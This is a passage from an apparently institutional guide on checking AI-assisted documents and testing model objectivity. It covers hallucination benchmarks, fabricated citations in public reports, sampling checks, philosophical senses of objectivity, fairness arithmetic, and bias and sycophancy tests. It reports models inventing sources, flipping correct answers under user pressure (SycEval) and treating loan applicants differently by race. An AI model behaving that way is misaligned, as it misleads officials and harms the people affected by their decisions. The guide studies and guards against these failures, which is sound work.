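Developers also publish their own hallucination rates, which can be very different from the ones above. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra. The hallucination rate was 4.2% in the early copies and 2% by the evening, and OpenAI kept changing it afterwards. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates. Even 4.2% is far below the 50% that Artificial Analysis measured for the same model, using its own questions and denominator.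 An institution that quotes a rate should therefore record the test it comes from, what it is a share of and the date.

For a ministry's own questions, AA-Omniscience is useful only for judging whether a model abstains when it lacks the information to answer. It is less relevant to a system that searches official statistics before answering, because the test allows no search. The questions are also deliberately hard, so 13 wrong answers in 100 is not an estimate of the error rate on a ministry's everyday work. The ranking can also change with the subject. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) ranked Claude 4.1 Opus first in law, GPT-5.1 first in business and Grok 4 first in health.

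### Long conversations and cited sources

An official drafting a paper is more likely to have a conversation with a model and ask for sources than to ask it for one number. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to this in *HalluHard*. They wrote 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and computer code. Another model asked a follow-up question after each of the first two replies, so every conversation had three turns. The instructions required citations for factual claims.

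A checking program then took up to five claims from each reply, looked for the source cited for each claim and read its full text where it could. A claim failed if the source did not exist as cited or did not support the claim. For code, where citations are rare, the program looked for invented packages and functions. The hallucination rate here is the share of checked claims that failed (for code, the share of replies), so it can't be compared with the AA-Omniscience rate.

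Without web search, 60.0% of Claude Opus 4.5's output failed, averaged over the four subjects. With search, 30.2% did. The rate for GPT-5.2 in its thinking mode fell from 53.8% to 38.2% with search. However, GPT-5.2's rate on legal cases rose slightly with search, from 33.5% to 35.6%, and Claude's rate on code also rose slightly.

The most useful result for anyone checking documents is that models often cite real sources that don't support their claims. On the research questions, search cut the share of claims with a bad reference from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude. But even with search, the cited source did not support the claim in 51.6% of cases for GPT-5.2 and 29.5% for Claude. Checking only that GPT-5.2's sources existed would have caught about an eighth of its bad claims. The models failed partly because they could not open PDF files from the links they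 found, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs.

Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first reply reappeared later in the same conversation, and outside coding the failure rate tended to rise with each turn. Fan and colleagues suggest that the models were building on their own earlier mistakes. An official who finds an invented source should therefore probably start a new conversation instead of asking for a correction.

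These numbers describe models from late 2025, and newer ones may do much better. The checking program is also imperfect. Its verdicts on whether a source supported a claim matched those of human annotators 87.9% of the time, while the two humans agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. The benchmark covers only published material, so it doesn't measure how often a model misreads a ministry's own files.

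### Right once and right every time

Both of those tests report averages, which can hide a model that gets the same simple task right on one attempt and wrong on the next. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency on tasks that most people find easy, like counting the mugs in a picture, sorting a list or reading a chart. The benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families of four, each with an original prompt and three close variants that change details such as the names or layout. The researchers ran 18 models six times on every prompt, without tools.

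On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would be right on all sixteen tries, four at each of the four prompts in a family. The same five models averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 was right 91.2% of the time on a single try, but only an estimated 63.0% of the time on all sixteen.

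The leading models' errors cluster. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors fell at random, it would get sixteen in a row right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶), and the leading models do much better than that. On average across all the models, roughly half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the other half from prompts that it sometimes got right. Asking twice and comparing the answers, the safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested, can therefore catch the occasional errors but not the consistent ones. Asking a slightly different question is more likely to catch those, since in most families where one of the leading models failed, it failed on only one of the four prompts.

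Mistakes in reading images accounted for 73% of wrong answers, which matters for officials who paste scanned tables and charts into a model. Giving the models more time to reason helped far less with images than with text. In about 40% of the cases examined, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element, an error that would look plausible in a briefing. Few of the wrong answers came with a warning. By another model's count, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of their failures, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%.

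The researchers chose prompts that at least one model had already failed, so the benchmark exaggerates how often models fail at everyday tasks. It also contains no economics or law, but institutions can still use its method. For example, a ministry that uses a model to extract the same figure from forty regional bulletins can run the extraction several times on a few bulletins whose figures it already knows, and count the bulletins for which every run is right.

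### Four documents that nobody checked in time

In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte delivered a review of the system that automatically penalises Australian jobseekers who miss their obligations. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had commissioned the review for about A$440,000. After the department published it, Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited a colleague of his with a book she had not written. The review also attributed a quotation to a court judgment that does not contain it. In October the department published a corrected version, in which Deloitte disclosed that it had used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The new reference list had 127 entries, down from 141. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee, and the department maintained that the recommendations were unaffected.

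Deloitte disclosed that it had used AI but did not say that AI had caused the errors, so that part is an inference, though an easy one. More worryingly, Rudge observed that the corrected version sometimes replaced one invented reference with several real ones, which suggests that the writers had made the claim first and looked for support later. Even after a false reference is replaced, somebody still has to ask what the claim was based on.

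In the US case, a commission chaired by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report on children's health in May 2025 with more than 500 references. Reporters at the news outlet NOTUS found seven that did not exist. One was a paper on adolescent anxiety attributed to the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, who told them she had not written it. The health department called the problem minor citation and formatting errors, and the report went back online with replacement references. Nobody in the administration confirmed that AI had produced the references, but The Washington Post inferred it because some links contained a marker that OpenAI's software attaches to citations. Searching for the seven titles takes a few minutes, but apparently no one was assigned to do it before publication.

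The English High Court dealt with two further cases in a single ruling in June 2025, *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*. In the first, the barrister for a man seeking temporary accommodation from a London council cited five precedents that did not exist in a written argument. The council's lawyers discovered this when they could not find the cases. The barrister denied using AI. The court did not accept the barrister's explanation for the citations, and concluded that the barrister had either included false citations deliberately or used a generative AI tool.

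In the second case, a claimant was suing Qatar National Bank for £89.4 million. Of the 45 authorities in the claimant's documents, 18 did not exist, and many of the real ones did not contain the passages quoted from them or support the point at issue. The claimant admitted doing the research partly with AI tools, and the solicitor admitted relying on it without checking. This was an unusual failure of professional checking, because the lawyer had relied on the client for legal research. The court told lawyers to check AI research against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments.

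In each of these cases, an outsider or an opponent found the problem by looking for the source, which the writers could have done.

### A checking procedure

The procedure below works equally well on any document, whether a model helped to write it or people wrote it alone.

1. List the claims that carry the conclusion. For each factual claim, ask whether the recommendation would survive if the claim were false.
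2. Open the source of each one, starting from the publisher's own website or an official database and not from the model's link or summary.
3. Find the passage and confirm that it supports the claim as worded, including the place, period, population and unit.
4. Recompute every figure that the document derives from others.
5. Record the claim, the source, the page or table, the result, the name of the person who checked and the date.

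Suppose the finance ministry's model drafts a memo on the regional support payment. The memo puts the probability of high unemployment at 30%, the loss at 100 million and the cost of the payment at 20 million, and recommends paying. That recommendation depends on the loss figure. If the true loss were 60 million, the break-even probability would be 20 ÷ 60, or 33%, and the same 30% forecast would favour withholding the payment. If the memo also mentions when the region's main port opened, that date doesn't affect the recommendation, so a checker with one afternoon should leave it until last.

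The third step takes the longest, and people are most tempted to skip it. Suppose the memo reports that unemployment rose from 4.5% to 5.4% in a year. The checker finds both numbers in the statistical release, but the 4.5% is a raw figure and the 5.4% is seasonally adjusted, meaning that statisticians have removed the usual effects of the time of year. The increase of 0.9 points is therefore meaningless. The fourth step would not reveal this error because the subtraction is correct.

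If a claim has no source, the checker should mark it as unsupported and send it back to the writer, even if it sounds right. The writer can then find evidence, weaken the claim or delete it. Adding whichever source turns up first would repeat what seems to have happened with the Australian review.

Asking a model whether its own sources are real does not verify them. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether a precedent it had supplied was real. The answer was yes, but the precedent was invented. A separate program with search, like the one Fan and colleagues built, is more useful, especially for deciding which claims a person should check first. But if 12% of such a program's verdicts differ from those of human checkers, about 36 will differ in a document with 300 claims.

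The record in the fifth step lets a second person repeat the check, and it makes clear whose job the check was. A line that reads "regional accounts, table 4, row 12, agrees, checked by J. Novak on 3 March" takes a few seconds to write. If the line is blank, the person who signs the memo knows that nobody has looked. (Reviewers can also trust a model too readily to check it properly, which is a problem for the decision on how far to defer.)

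### Sampling, and what a clean sample proves

Checking claims is slow. Two postgraduate students needed around ten hours to extract and judge just over 120 claims for Fan and colleagues, or about five minutes per claim. At that speed, one person would need more than 33 hours to check a report with 400 claims. The practical approach is to check every claim the conclusion depends on and a random sample of the rest.

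The sample has to be random. Checking the first 30 references only tests the introduction, and results from references chosen because they look suspicious can't be generalised to the whole document. Numbering the claims and using a spreadsheet to select them at random is enough. It also makes sense to draw extra samples from the kinds of claim where models do worst, such as exact figures on obscure subjects, quotations and anything read from an image, and to report those results separately.

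If a share *p* of the claims in a long document is false, the probability that *n* randomly chosen claims all turn out to be sound is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 10% and *n* at 30, the formula gives 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. So if 30 claims all pass, a false share of 10% or more is unlikely. The upper limit on the false share, with 95% confidence, is the *p* that makes the formula equal to 0.05. If all the claims checked pass, the limit is 9.5% for 30 claims, 5% for 59 and 1% for 299. A good approximation is 3 divided by the number of claims checked.

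These limits are weaker than most people expect. A check of 30 claims could find no errors in a report of 400 that contains more than 30 false ones. Checks are more likely to catch errors when they are common, as the two public scandals with known counts show. In the English banking case, 18 of 45 authorities did not exist, and a random check of five would have had a 93% chance of finding at least one of them. In the American report on children's health, seven of roughly 500 references did not exist, and a random check of 30 would have had about a 65% chance of missing all seven.

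Sampling is unlikely to catch a single decisive error. If one claim in 200 is false, a sample of 30 misses it 85% of the time. A reviewer should therefore check every claim the conclusion depends on, rather than only those that fall in the sample.

One false claim in the sample should change the plan. If one of 30 claims is false, the 95% upper limit on the error rate rises from 9.5% to about 15%. More importantly, errors tend to share causes. An invented quotation suggests that the writer did not open the sources for that part of the document, so it makes sense to check the whole part and find out how the writer produced it.

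The limits also assume that the checker never misses a false claim. If checkers miss a quarter of them, the limit for 30 clean claims rises from 9.5% to about 13%. An institution can estimate the share of false claims that checkers miss by having a second person repeat some of the checks, or by planting a few known errors in a draft and counting how many the checkers find.

A clean sample shows only that the stated claims are likely to match their sources. The sources may be wrong, and the document may have left out something important. Results from similar documents can be combined, however. If the ministry samples 30 claims from each of twenty memos and all 600 pass, the upper limit on the rate of mismatched claims in that kind of memo falls to about 0.5%, as long as the model, the instructions and the type of question have stayed the same. None of the public benchmarks can supply this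 figure for the ministry's own work.

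## Testing whether a model's judgement is objective

Suppose every number in the ministry's memo on regional unemployment passes the check. The memo also calls the local labour market "fragile", but no statistical release ranks regions by fragility. An official who asks whether that assessment is objective could mean several things. The ministry can test for most of them in an afternoon, but it can't test for a complete absence of value judgements, because any assessment definite enough to act on contains some.

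### What "objective" can mean

The philosopher Heather Douglas (2013) distinguishes eight senses of "objectivity" in *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity*. In all of them, people who call a result objective are inviting others to trust it, but the grounds for trust differ. The table lists each sense with a check that an institution could apply to a model.

| Sense | What it requires | A check on a model |
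|---|---|---|
| Procedural | The same case gets the same result, whoever handles it | Reword the question, or change an irrelevant detail |
| Detached | Wishes do not take the place of evidence | Reveal which answer the asker hopes for |
| Value-neutral | The position is balanced across the values in dispute | Swap the political side of the request |
| Concordant | Competent observers agree without conferring | Compare the answers with those of an expert panel |
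| Interactive | The result survives open argument | Give good and bad objections, and see which ones change the answer |
| Convergent | Independent methods reach the same result | Compare with a statistical model or a regional office |
| Manipulable | The result works when people use it for something else | Act on it repeatedly and record what happens |
| Value-free | No values enter the reasoning | None |

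Douglas argues that none of these senses reduces to another, so a model can pass a check for one and fail a check for another. Multiple-choice exams are objective in the procedural sense because every marker who uses the key gets the same score, but the choice of questions and pass mark reflects someone's view of what matters. Similarly, a model might call the region fragile in all of a hundred runs because its training gave too much weight to dependence on a single employer.

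Helen Longino, another philosopher of science, treats objectivity as a property of a community rather than of a single reasoner. Douglas quotes her definition: "A method of inquiry is objective to the degree that it permits transformative criticism." Her conditions are recognised channels for criticism, shared standards for judging it, a community that responds to it, and equally distributed intellectual authority. A model answering one official in a chat window meets few of these conditions. The ministry could meet them by sending the draft to the regional office and requiring the writer to answer its objections.

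Longino also points out, in *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, that truth, accuracy and honesty are values, and nobody wants to remove them. The dispute is about social and practical values, such as views on how much a society should spend to protect a region from a downturn that may never come.

### Why accepting a claim takes a value judgement

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gives the classic argument that such values can't be kept out. It starts from the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. The decision therefore includes a value judgement, even if the scientist never notices making it.

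People can accept a false claim or reject a true one, and they can't weigh those errors without a view on how bad each is. Philosophers call this problem inductive risk. Brown's *Is Science Really Value Free and Objective?* gives the example of regulators assessing whether a chemical is toxic. A demanding standard of proof for toxicity lets more harmful chemicals through, while a lax one leads to unnecessary regulation. Collecting more data reduces both errors, but someone still has to decide when to stop.

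Douglas argues that values can legitimately help decide which errors are more tolerable, but can't take the place of evidence. A ministry may demand less evidence before it calls a region fragile if missing a downturn would cost five times as much as an unneeded payment, but not because a minister has promised money there. Douglas goes further on science that informs public policy, arguing that value-free work is "unacceptable science" rather than an ideal or an illusion, because people who ignore the consequences of error will set their standards of evidence badly.

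A model that writes "fragile" has accepted a hypothesis in Rudner's sense. Its training determined how much evidence is enough to use the word, without any input from the ministry.

### Reporting a probability instead

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, made a well-known attempt to escape the argument. He agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires value judgements, and concluded that scientists should stop accepting hypotheses and instead report how probable each one is, leaving the decision to the people who have to act.

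Jeffrey's example is a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of active virus. A physician wants to inoculate children with it and a vet wants to inoculate monkeys. The same probability could be high enough for the monkeys and too low for the children. A scientist who simply declares the batch safe or unsafe would then give one of them the wrong advice. Reporting the probability instead lets the physician and the vet each decide whether to use the batch.

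A model's probability forecast can serve users who act at different thresholds. The finance ministry should make its support payment when the probability of high unemployment is above 20%. A bank deciding whether to tighten its lending in the region might have a threshold of 40%. If the forecast is 30%, the ministry should pay and the bank should hold off, given their different costs. If the model had written only that unemployment "will probably stay below 6%", that would have been just as accurate, but the ministry might not have paid.

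Artificial Analysis builds a similar idea into its Decision Index, a set of tests for models that choose between options. Users typically act on such a model's answer when its confidence is above some threshold, and otherwise pass the question to a person. Artificial Analysis (2026) scores each answer as

50 × (1 + *c* − (*p* − *c*)²)

where *p* is the probability the model gives its chosen answer and *c* is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer at 90% confidence scores 99.5 and a wrong one 9.5. At 60% confidence, the scores are 92 and 32. The formula gives the average payoff over all possible thresholds, so the firm doesn't have to pick one for its users. But an equal average is also a choice. A court that acts only above 95% confidence has little interest in how a model performs at a threshold of 10%.

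Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 30% has accepted the hypothesis that 30% is the right figure. Jeffrey answered that accepting that hypothesis is no more the scientist's job than accepting any other. He conceded, though, that the objection was one of the most serious and that the difficulties with the probability view might be fatal to it.

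Suppose a ministry asks the model the same question five times and gets 18%, 24%, 30%, 31% and 40%. Only the first figure is below the 20% threshold. An official has to decide whether to report the middle figure, report the range, or report nothing until someone has done more work. How much effort to put into a more precise estimate depends on how harmful an error would be.

People make other choices before the model produces a number. Somebody decided to ask about 6% unemployment rather than long-term unemployment or wages. The developer decided how much to reward abstention in training, which affects whether the ministry gets a number. Jeffrey's reply is good advice for forecasts, and institutions should ask for probabilities wherever they can. This lets the right people make the largest value choice, but the developer and whoever wrote the question still make several smaller ones.

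### A choice that arithmetic forces

Sometimes a value choice remains even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose a benefits office uses a model to flag claims that contain errors. In group A, 50% of claims contain an error, and in group B 20% do. To treat the groups alike, the office wants the model to have a precision of 80% in both, meaning that 80% of flagged claims contain an error, and to miss 20% of the errors in both.

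| Per 1,000 claims | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with an error | 500 | 200 |
| Errors flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Errors missed | 100 | 40 |
| Correct claims | 500 | 800 |
| Correct claims flagged | 100 | 40 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The false-positive rate is the share of correct claims that the model flags. An honest claimant in group A is four times as likely to face an investigation as one in group B, although the model meets both of the office's standards exactly.

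No adjustment to the model can prevent this while those standards hold. If a share *p* of a group's claims contain an error, and the model misses a share FNR (the false-negative rate) of them, it correctly flags *p*(1 − FNR) of all claims. With a precision of PPV (positive predictive value), each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Dividing the false flags by the share of correct claims, 1 − *p*, gives

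FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For group A this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%, and for group B it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5%. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this identity in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, a 2017 paper on the scores that American courts use to predict reoffending.

The office can equalise the false-positive rates only by making the model worse on another measure. It could lower group A's rate to 5% at the same precision, but the model would miss 80% of group A's errors instead of 20%. It could raise group B's rate to 20% while still missing 20% of errors, but half of the claims flagged in group B would be correct, so the office would investigate more honest people. A better model would make fewer mistakes overall and narrow the gap. But as long as the two groups make errors at different rates and the model sometimes flags correct claims,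 precision, the false-positive rate and the share of errors missed can't all be equal across the groups.

Which measure matters most depends on whether the office cares more about how likely a flagged claim is to be wrong, how many errors it recovers or how often it troubles honest people. If the model reports a probability for each claim, as Jeffrey would advise, the office still has to make that choice. The office should also ask where the 50% and 20% came from. If it has investigated group A more thoroughly, it will have found more of that group's errors, and the recorded rates will differ more than the true ones.

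### Reordering and rewording the question

The remaining senses of objectivity are easier to test. An invariance test checks whether a judgement stays the same when something irrelevant to it changes, and the easiest thing to change is the form of the question. The ministry can ask the model whether the labour market is fragile or robust, whether it is robust or fragile, and whether it is true that the market is not fragile.

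AA-Symmetry, part of the Decision Index, does this with 120 questions and 440 variations. Some variations reorder the options, others swap their labels, and others negate a yes-or-no question. The models are mostly decision models, which choose from a fixed list and give a probability for each option instead of writing text. Artificial Analysis gives a question a score of 0 if the most probable option changes between its forms. Otherwise the score is 1 minus the range, across the forms, of

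(*p* − 1/*K*) / (1 − 1/*K*)

where *p* is the probability of that option and *K* is the number of options. The formula rescales the probability so that pure chance counts as 0 and certainty as 1. If a model gives "fragile" a probability of 70% in one form and 60% in the other, with two options, the rescaled values are 0.4 and 0.2, and the score is 0.8. If "fragile" falls to 45% in one form, the score is 0.

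In November 2026, Mammoth 27B chose the same answer across all variations on 99% of questions, Drex Max v1.1 on 91%, GLiDE v1.2 on 88% and Clef on 67%. Drex Max narrowly led the decision models on the overall index, but its choice depended on the wording for about one question in eleven. Mammoth often abstained, and did so consistently, which makes its score less impressive. A model that answered "I don't know" to every question would score 100% for consistency. Institutions should therefore always read consistency scores alongside accuracy scores.

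The definition of consistency matters too. Artificial Analysis' *SubQ Snap 1.3 scores 77 on the Decision Index v2.1* (2026) reports that the leading model scored 92 on a later version of the test but was consistent on only 69% of questions. A changed choice scores 0, so the model can't have changed its choice on more than 8% of questions. Shifts in confidence presumably also count as inconsistency.

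For language models in general, *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) found that replacing words without changing the meaning lowered test scores for nearly all the models and tasks tested. Changing the sentence structure had mixed effects and occasionally raised scores. Larger models were not consistently more robust, so a ministry can't assume that a more expensive version will solve the problem.

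The ministry should run the unchanged question several times before attributing differences in the model's verdicts to the wording. A model that gives different verdicts on identical questions will also give different verdicts on reworded ones, so only the variation beyond what the unchanged question produces is due to the rewording.

### Changing only the person's group

When a model assesses people, the equivalent test is to copy a file, change only the person's group and compare the model's decisions. Bowen, Price and colleagues did this in 2024 in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*. They varied the stated race and credit score in 1,000 real American mortgage applications and asked language models whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. Among applicants with a low credit score of 640, the main model recommended approving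 about 95% of white applicants and fewer than 80% of otherwise identical Black applicants. Models from three leading companies showed disparities of this kind.

Telling the model to use no bias in its decisions eliminated the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates. This is encouraging because the instruction is easy to add, but it also means that a small change to a prompt can change how a system treats people. The models in that experiment are now several generations old, so its design is more useful to institutions today than its results. An institution should run the test on the exact prompt and model it will use, and repeat it whenever either changes.

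A few hundred files are enough to find a large effect. Suppose the benefits office runs 200 files twice, once with the claimant in group A and once in group B, and 15 verdicts change. The claimant does worse in group A in 12 of those cases and worse in group B in three. If the group had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would happen about 3.5% of the time. That is reason enough to test more files before using the system. A split of eight to seven would suggest that the model is erratic, which is a different fault from favouring one group.

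This test detects only the effect of the detail that changes. If the model isn't given a claimant's group but treats a certain postcode as a warning sign, swapping the stated group won't reveal this, even though most people with that postcode may belong to group A. The office can vary the postcode too, but it then has to decide whether the postcode is relevant to the claim, as it is for flood damage.

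### Swapping the political side

Tests for political bias come in two forms. In the simpler one, the tester keeps the content fixed and changes the label. The ministry could ask the model to assess a spending plan attributed to the governing party, and then the same plan attributed to the opposition. Any systematic difference between the assessments is a fault, because the plan is identical.

In the other form, the tester asks for opposite things, such as the best case for a higher minimum wage and the best case against one. The replies should differ in content, so the tester has to judge whether the model was equally willing to engage with both requests and whether it argued both cases equally thoroughly and well.

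Anthropic, which makes Claude, published a test of this second kind in November 2025. It used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, and a Claude model graded whether the two replies to each pair were of similar quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed on 97% of pairs, Grok 4 on 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94%, GPT-5 on 89% and Llama 4 on 66%. The gaps among the top four are too small to guide a purchase, but Llama 4's result is clearly worse. Anthropic also released the prompts and the grading method, so an institution can repeat the test on newer models.

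The pairs reflect American politics. A ministry in another country would need to write its own pairs, preferably with one author from each side of the local dispute, because a single author may write a polite request for one side and a crude one for the other.

### Letting the asker's preference show

Models can learn in training to agree with the user, and this is the bias that officials are most likely to cause themselves. To measure it, the ministry can ask for the probability of high unemployment in three separate conversations. The first question is neutral, the second mentions that the minister hopes to avoid the payment, and the third mentions that the minister hopes to make it. If the answer to the first is 30% and the answer to the second is 18%, the hint alone has reversed the decision.

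*SycEval*, by Fanous and colleagues (2025), tested how versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini respond when a user disputes their answers to mathematical and medical questions. The models changed their answers in 58% of cases, going from wrong to right in 44% and from right to wrong in 15%. Objections that included a citation produced the most changes from right to wrong.

The two kinds of change need separate counts, because Longino's account of objectivity requires a response to criticism. A model that never changed its answer would score perfectly on a test that only counted how often it gave in to the user, but it would be useless for working through a problem. The ministry wants a model that changes its answer when given a good reason and keeps it when given a bad one. To test this, it can choose a few questions with known answers and prepare two objections for each, one sound and one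 that only sounds learned. The models in *SycEval* are old, but repeating the test on a newer model takes about an hour.

A simple precaution is to keep the preferred answer out of the prompt. This can be hard in a ministry because the briefing documents that officials paste into the model often contain the minister's position.

### Comparing models with a panel of economists

Institutions also want to know whether a model's judgements match those of experts. The Clark Center at the University of Chicago has polled leading academic economists on policy questions since 2011. Gürdal and Torul (2026), in *Silicon Experts*, put 885 of the Center's propositions to 15 models and compared the replies with 45,983 answers from 179 economists. Each model chose one of five positions, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", gave a short reason and rated its confidence from 1 to 10. Most of the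 models ran without an extended reasoning mode, so they might do better in ordinary use.

A match means the model chose the panel's most common answer. The table shows some of the results, with confidence converted to a percentage.

| | Matched the panel | Within one position | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 64.6% | 95.4% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.6% | 96.4% | 67.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.2% | 94.0% | 80.4% |
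| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.9% | 96.6% | 64.9% |
| Grok 4.1 | 45.2% | 78.0% | 84.1% |
| The economists themselves | 52.4% | – | 57.8% |

Thirteen of the fifteen models matched the panel's most common answer more often than the panel's members did. That doesn't make them better economists, because the measure counts every dissenting economist as wrong, including those who turn out to be right. A model that had learned nothing but the most common answer to each question would score 100%. Gürdal and Torul acknowledge that this answer may have the support of only 40% of the panel.

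The models did worst where advice is most valuable. They matched the panel less often on recent questions, but about three quarters of that trend disappeared once Gürdal and Torul accounted for how divided and uncertain the economists were. In some contested areas of finance and macroeconomics, the match rate fell below 40% while the models' confidence stayed high. Stated confidence was a poor guide to whether an individual answer matched the panel. Each model's average confidence differed by at most 0.57 points on the ten-point scale between answers that matched and answers that didn't. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to apply Jeffrey's advice by asking a model how sure it is, although confidence in an opinion is not quite the same as the probability of an event.

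Agreement among several models is weaker evidence than agreement among several economists. Douglas warns that agreement between methods is good evidence only if the methods are independent, and the models evidently aren't. On average, two models chose the same position 69.4% of the time, compared with 39.1% for two economists. On the most contested third of the questions, the figures were 61.0% and 31.2%. Models from different companies agreed almost as often as models from the same company.

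Gürdal and Torul also tested whether models favour one of two schools of economics. The "freshwater" school is market-oriented and associated with Chicago, while the "saltwater" school is more favourable to government intervention and associated with Harvard, MIT and Berkeley. On the same question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 3.8 percentage points more likely to match a freshwater economist than one from neither school, and 1.9 points more likely to match a saltwater one. For GPT-5.2 the figures were 1.8 and 1.9 points. Gürdal and Torul describe a freshwater bias in most models, but for several of them the gap between the two schools is small compared with the margin of error.

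Their analysis of the models' written reasons suggests the opposite lean. On 346 questions that divide the two schools, the reasoning of 14 of the 15 models was closer to a simulated Daron Acemoglu, of MIT, than to a simulated John Cochrane, of the Hoover Institution. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the views of both simulated economists, so the result partly reflects how that model portrays them. Together, the results don't establish a consistent lean in either direction. All 15 models matched American panellists more often than European ones, by 3.2 points in the case of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and this clearer finding matters more to a European ministry.

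Agreement with experts is what Douglas calls concordant objectivity, and it has the same weaknesses. Observers can share a mistake, or share values that lead them all to overlook the same thing, and someone has to decide who counts as competent. Models may also have seen the experts' answers in training, because the Clark Center publishes its panel's results. Gemini 1.5 Pro's errors rose sharply on propositions dated after its training cutoff, which suggests that it had partly learned the earlier answers, though Claude 3 Haiku's did not. When a model repeats a consensus from its training text, it adds no evidence for that consensus. The comparison is still a useful screen, because if a model often differs widely from the panel, as Grok 4.1 did, the disagreement needs an explanation before anyone relies on the model.

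### Government rules and developers' own tests

A US executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, set two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. The "truth-seeking" principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The "ideological neutrality" principle requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and bars developers from deliberately building in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write both principles into their contracts.

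The first principle is sensible, and much of it can be tested with the methods for measuring hallucination and abstention. The second has drawn more criticism. The order's example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, a cause associated with one side of American politics, so the rule doesn't treat the two sides equally. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, argued that the order pressures companies to censor their models to win contracts. The order also sets no pass mark and prescribes no test, which leaves agencies to decide what counts as neutral. The most defensible part of the second principle is its exception for judgements that users can see. Douglas likewise wants experts to state their value judgements openly so that others can examine them.

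Developers also test their own models, though they have an interest in the results. In October 2025, OpenAI published a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. One of its own models graded the replies for five faults, such as presenting an opinion as the model's own or covering only one side. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias than its predecessors, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies showed signs of political bias. The second figure has the same weakness as many hallucination rates, because it is a share of all replies and most ChatGPT conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one in a hundred replies were political, 0.01% of all replies would be 1% of the political ones.

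In both companies' tests, the developer chose the topics, defined bias and used a model to apply the definition. Anthropic repeated its grading with other models, including one of OpenAI's, which guards against a grader that favours its own company's replies. But models often agree with one another about economics, so they may well all miss the same biases. An institution can reduce this risk by having people from different political sides grade a sample of the replies without knowing which model wrote them.

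Even a well-graded test of symmetry can conflict with accuracy. Suppose a ministry asks a model to argue that a new tariff will raise consumer prices, and then to argue that it will lower them. Two equally persuasive essays would get full marks for even-handedness, but if the evidence strongly favours one side, an official who reads both will think the question is open. Someone has to decide which questions are open enough to deserve equal treatment, and the ministry should know who made that decision for the model it buys.

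## Checking whether the relevant factors were considered

The tests of objectivity mostly change things that should not matter, such as the wording of a question or a claimant's group. A model can pass all of them and still fail to account for the fact that should have decided the case. Officials who ask whether a model considered "all relevant factors" are trying to guard against this, but no person or machine considers everything, because almost anything has some effect. A region's unemployment, for example, is affected by the weather and by the exchange rate of a country that buys the region's machine parts.

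### A standard that someone can meet

A more workable standard is that no omitted factor would have changed the decision. The finance ministry's forecast is 30%, and it should make the support payment if the forecast is above 20%. If an overlooked fact would lower the forecast to 27%, the ministry should still pay, so the omission is harmless. Reviewers therefore need to look only for facts that would lower the forecast by at least 10 points.

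Small omissions can add up to a large error. Three overlooked facts that each take off 4 points would bring the forecast down to 18%, although none of them matters alone. The standard therefore has to apply to omitted factors together as well as individually. It also depends on who is deciding. A fact that raises the forecast to 42% would not change the ministry's decision but would reverse that of a bank that tightens lending above 40%, so a review done for the ministry is not good enough for the bank.

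A more serious objection is that people may have a right to have what they submit considered even when it would not change the result. A claimant who sends a medical letter to a benefits office wants someone to read it, even if the claim would fail anyway. The standard does not address this objection, so for courts and benefits offices it is only a minimum, and they must also meet their duty to hear people.

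No one can prove that all the relevant factors were considered, because no one can list what they have overlooked. Reviewers can only report where they looked and how strong a missing fact would have to be to change the conclusion.

### Four ways a factor drops out

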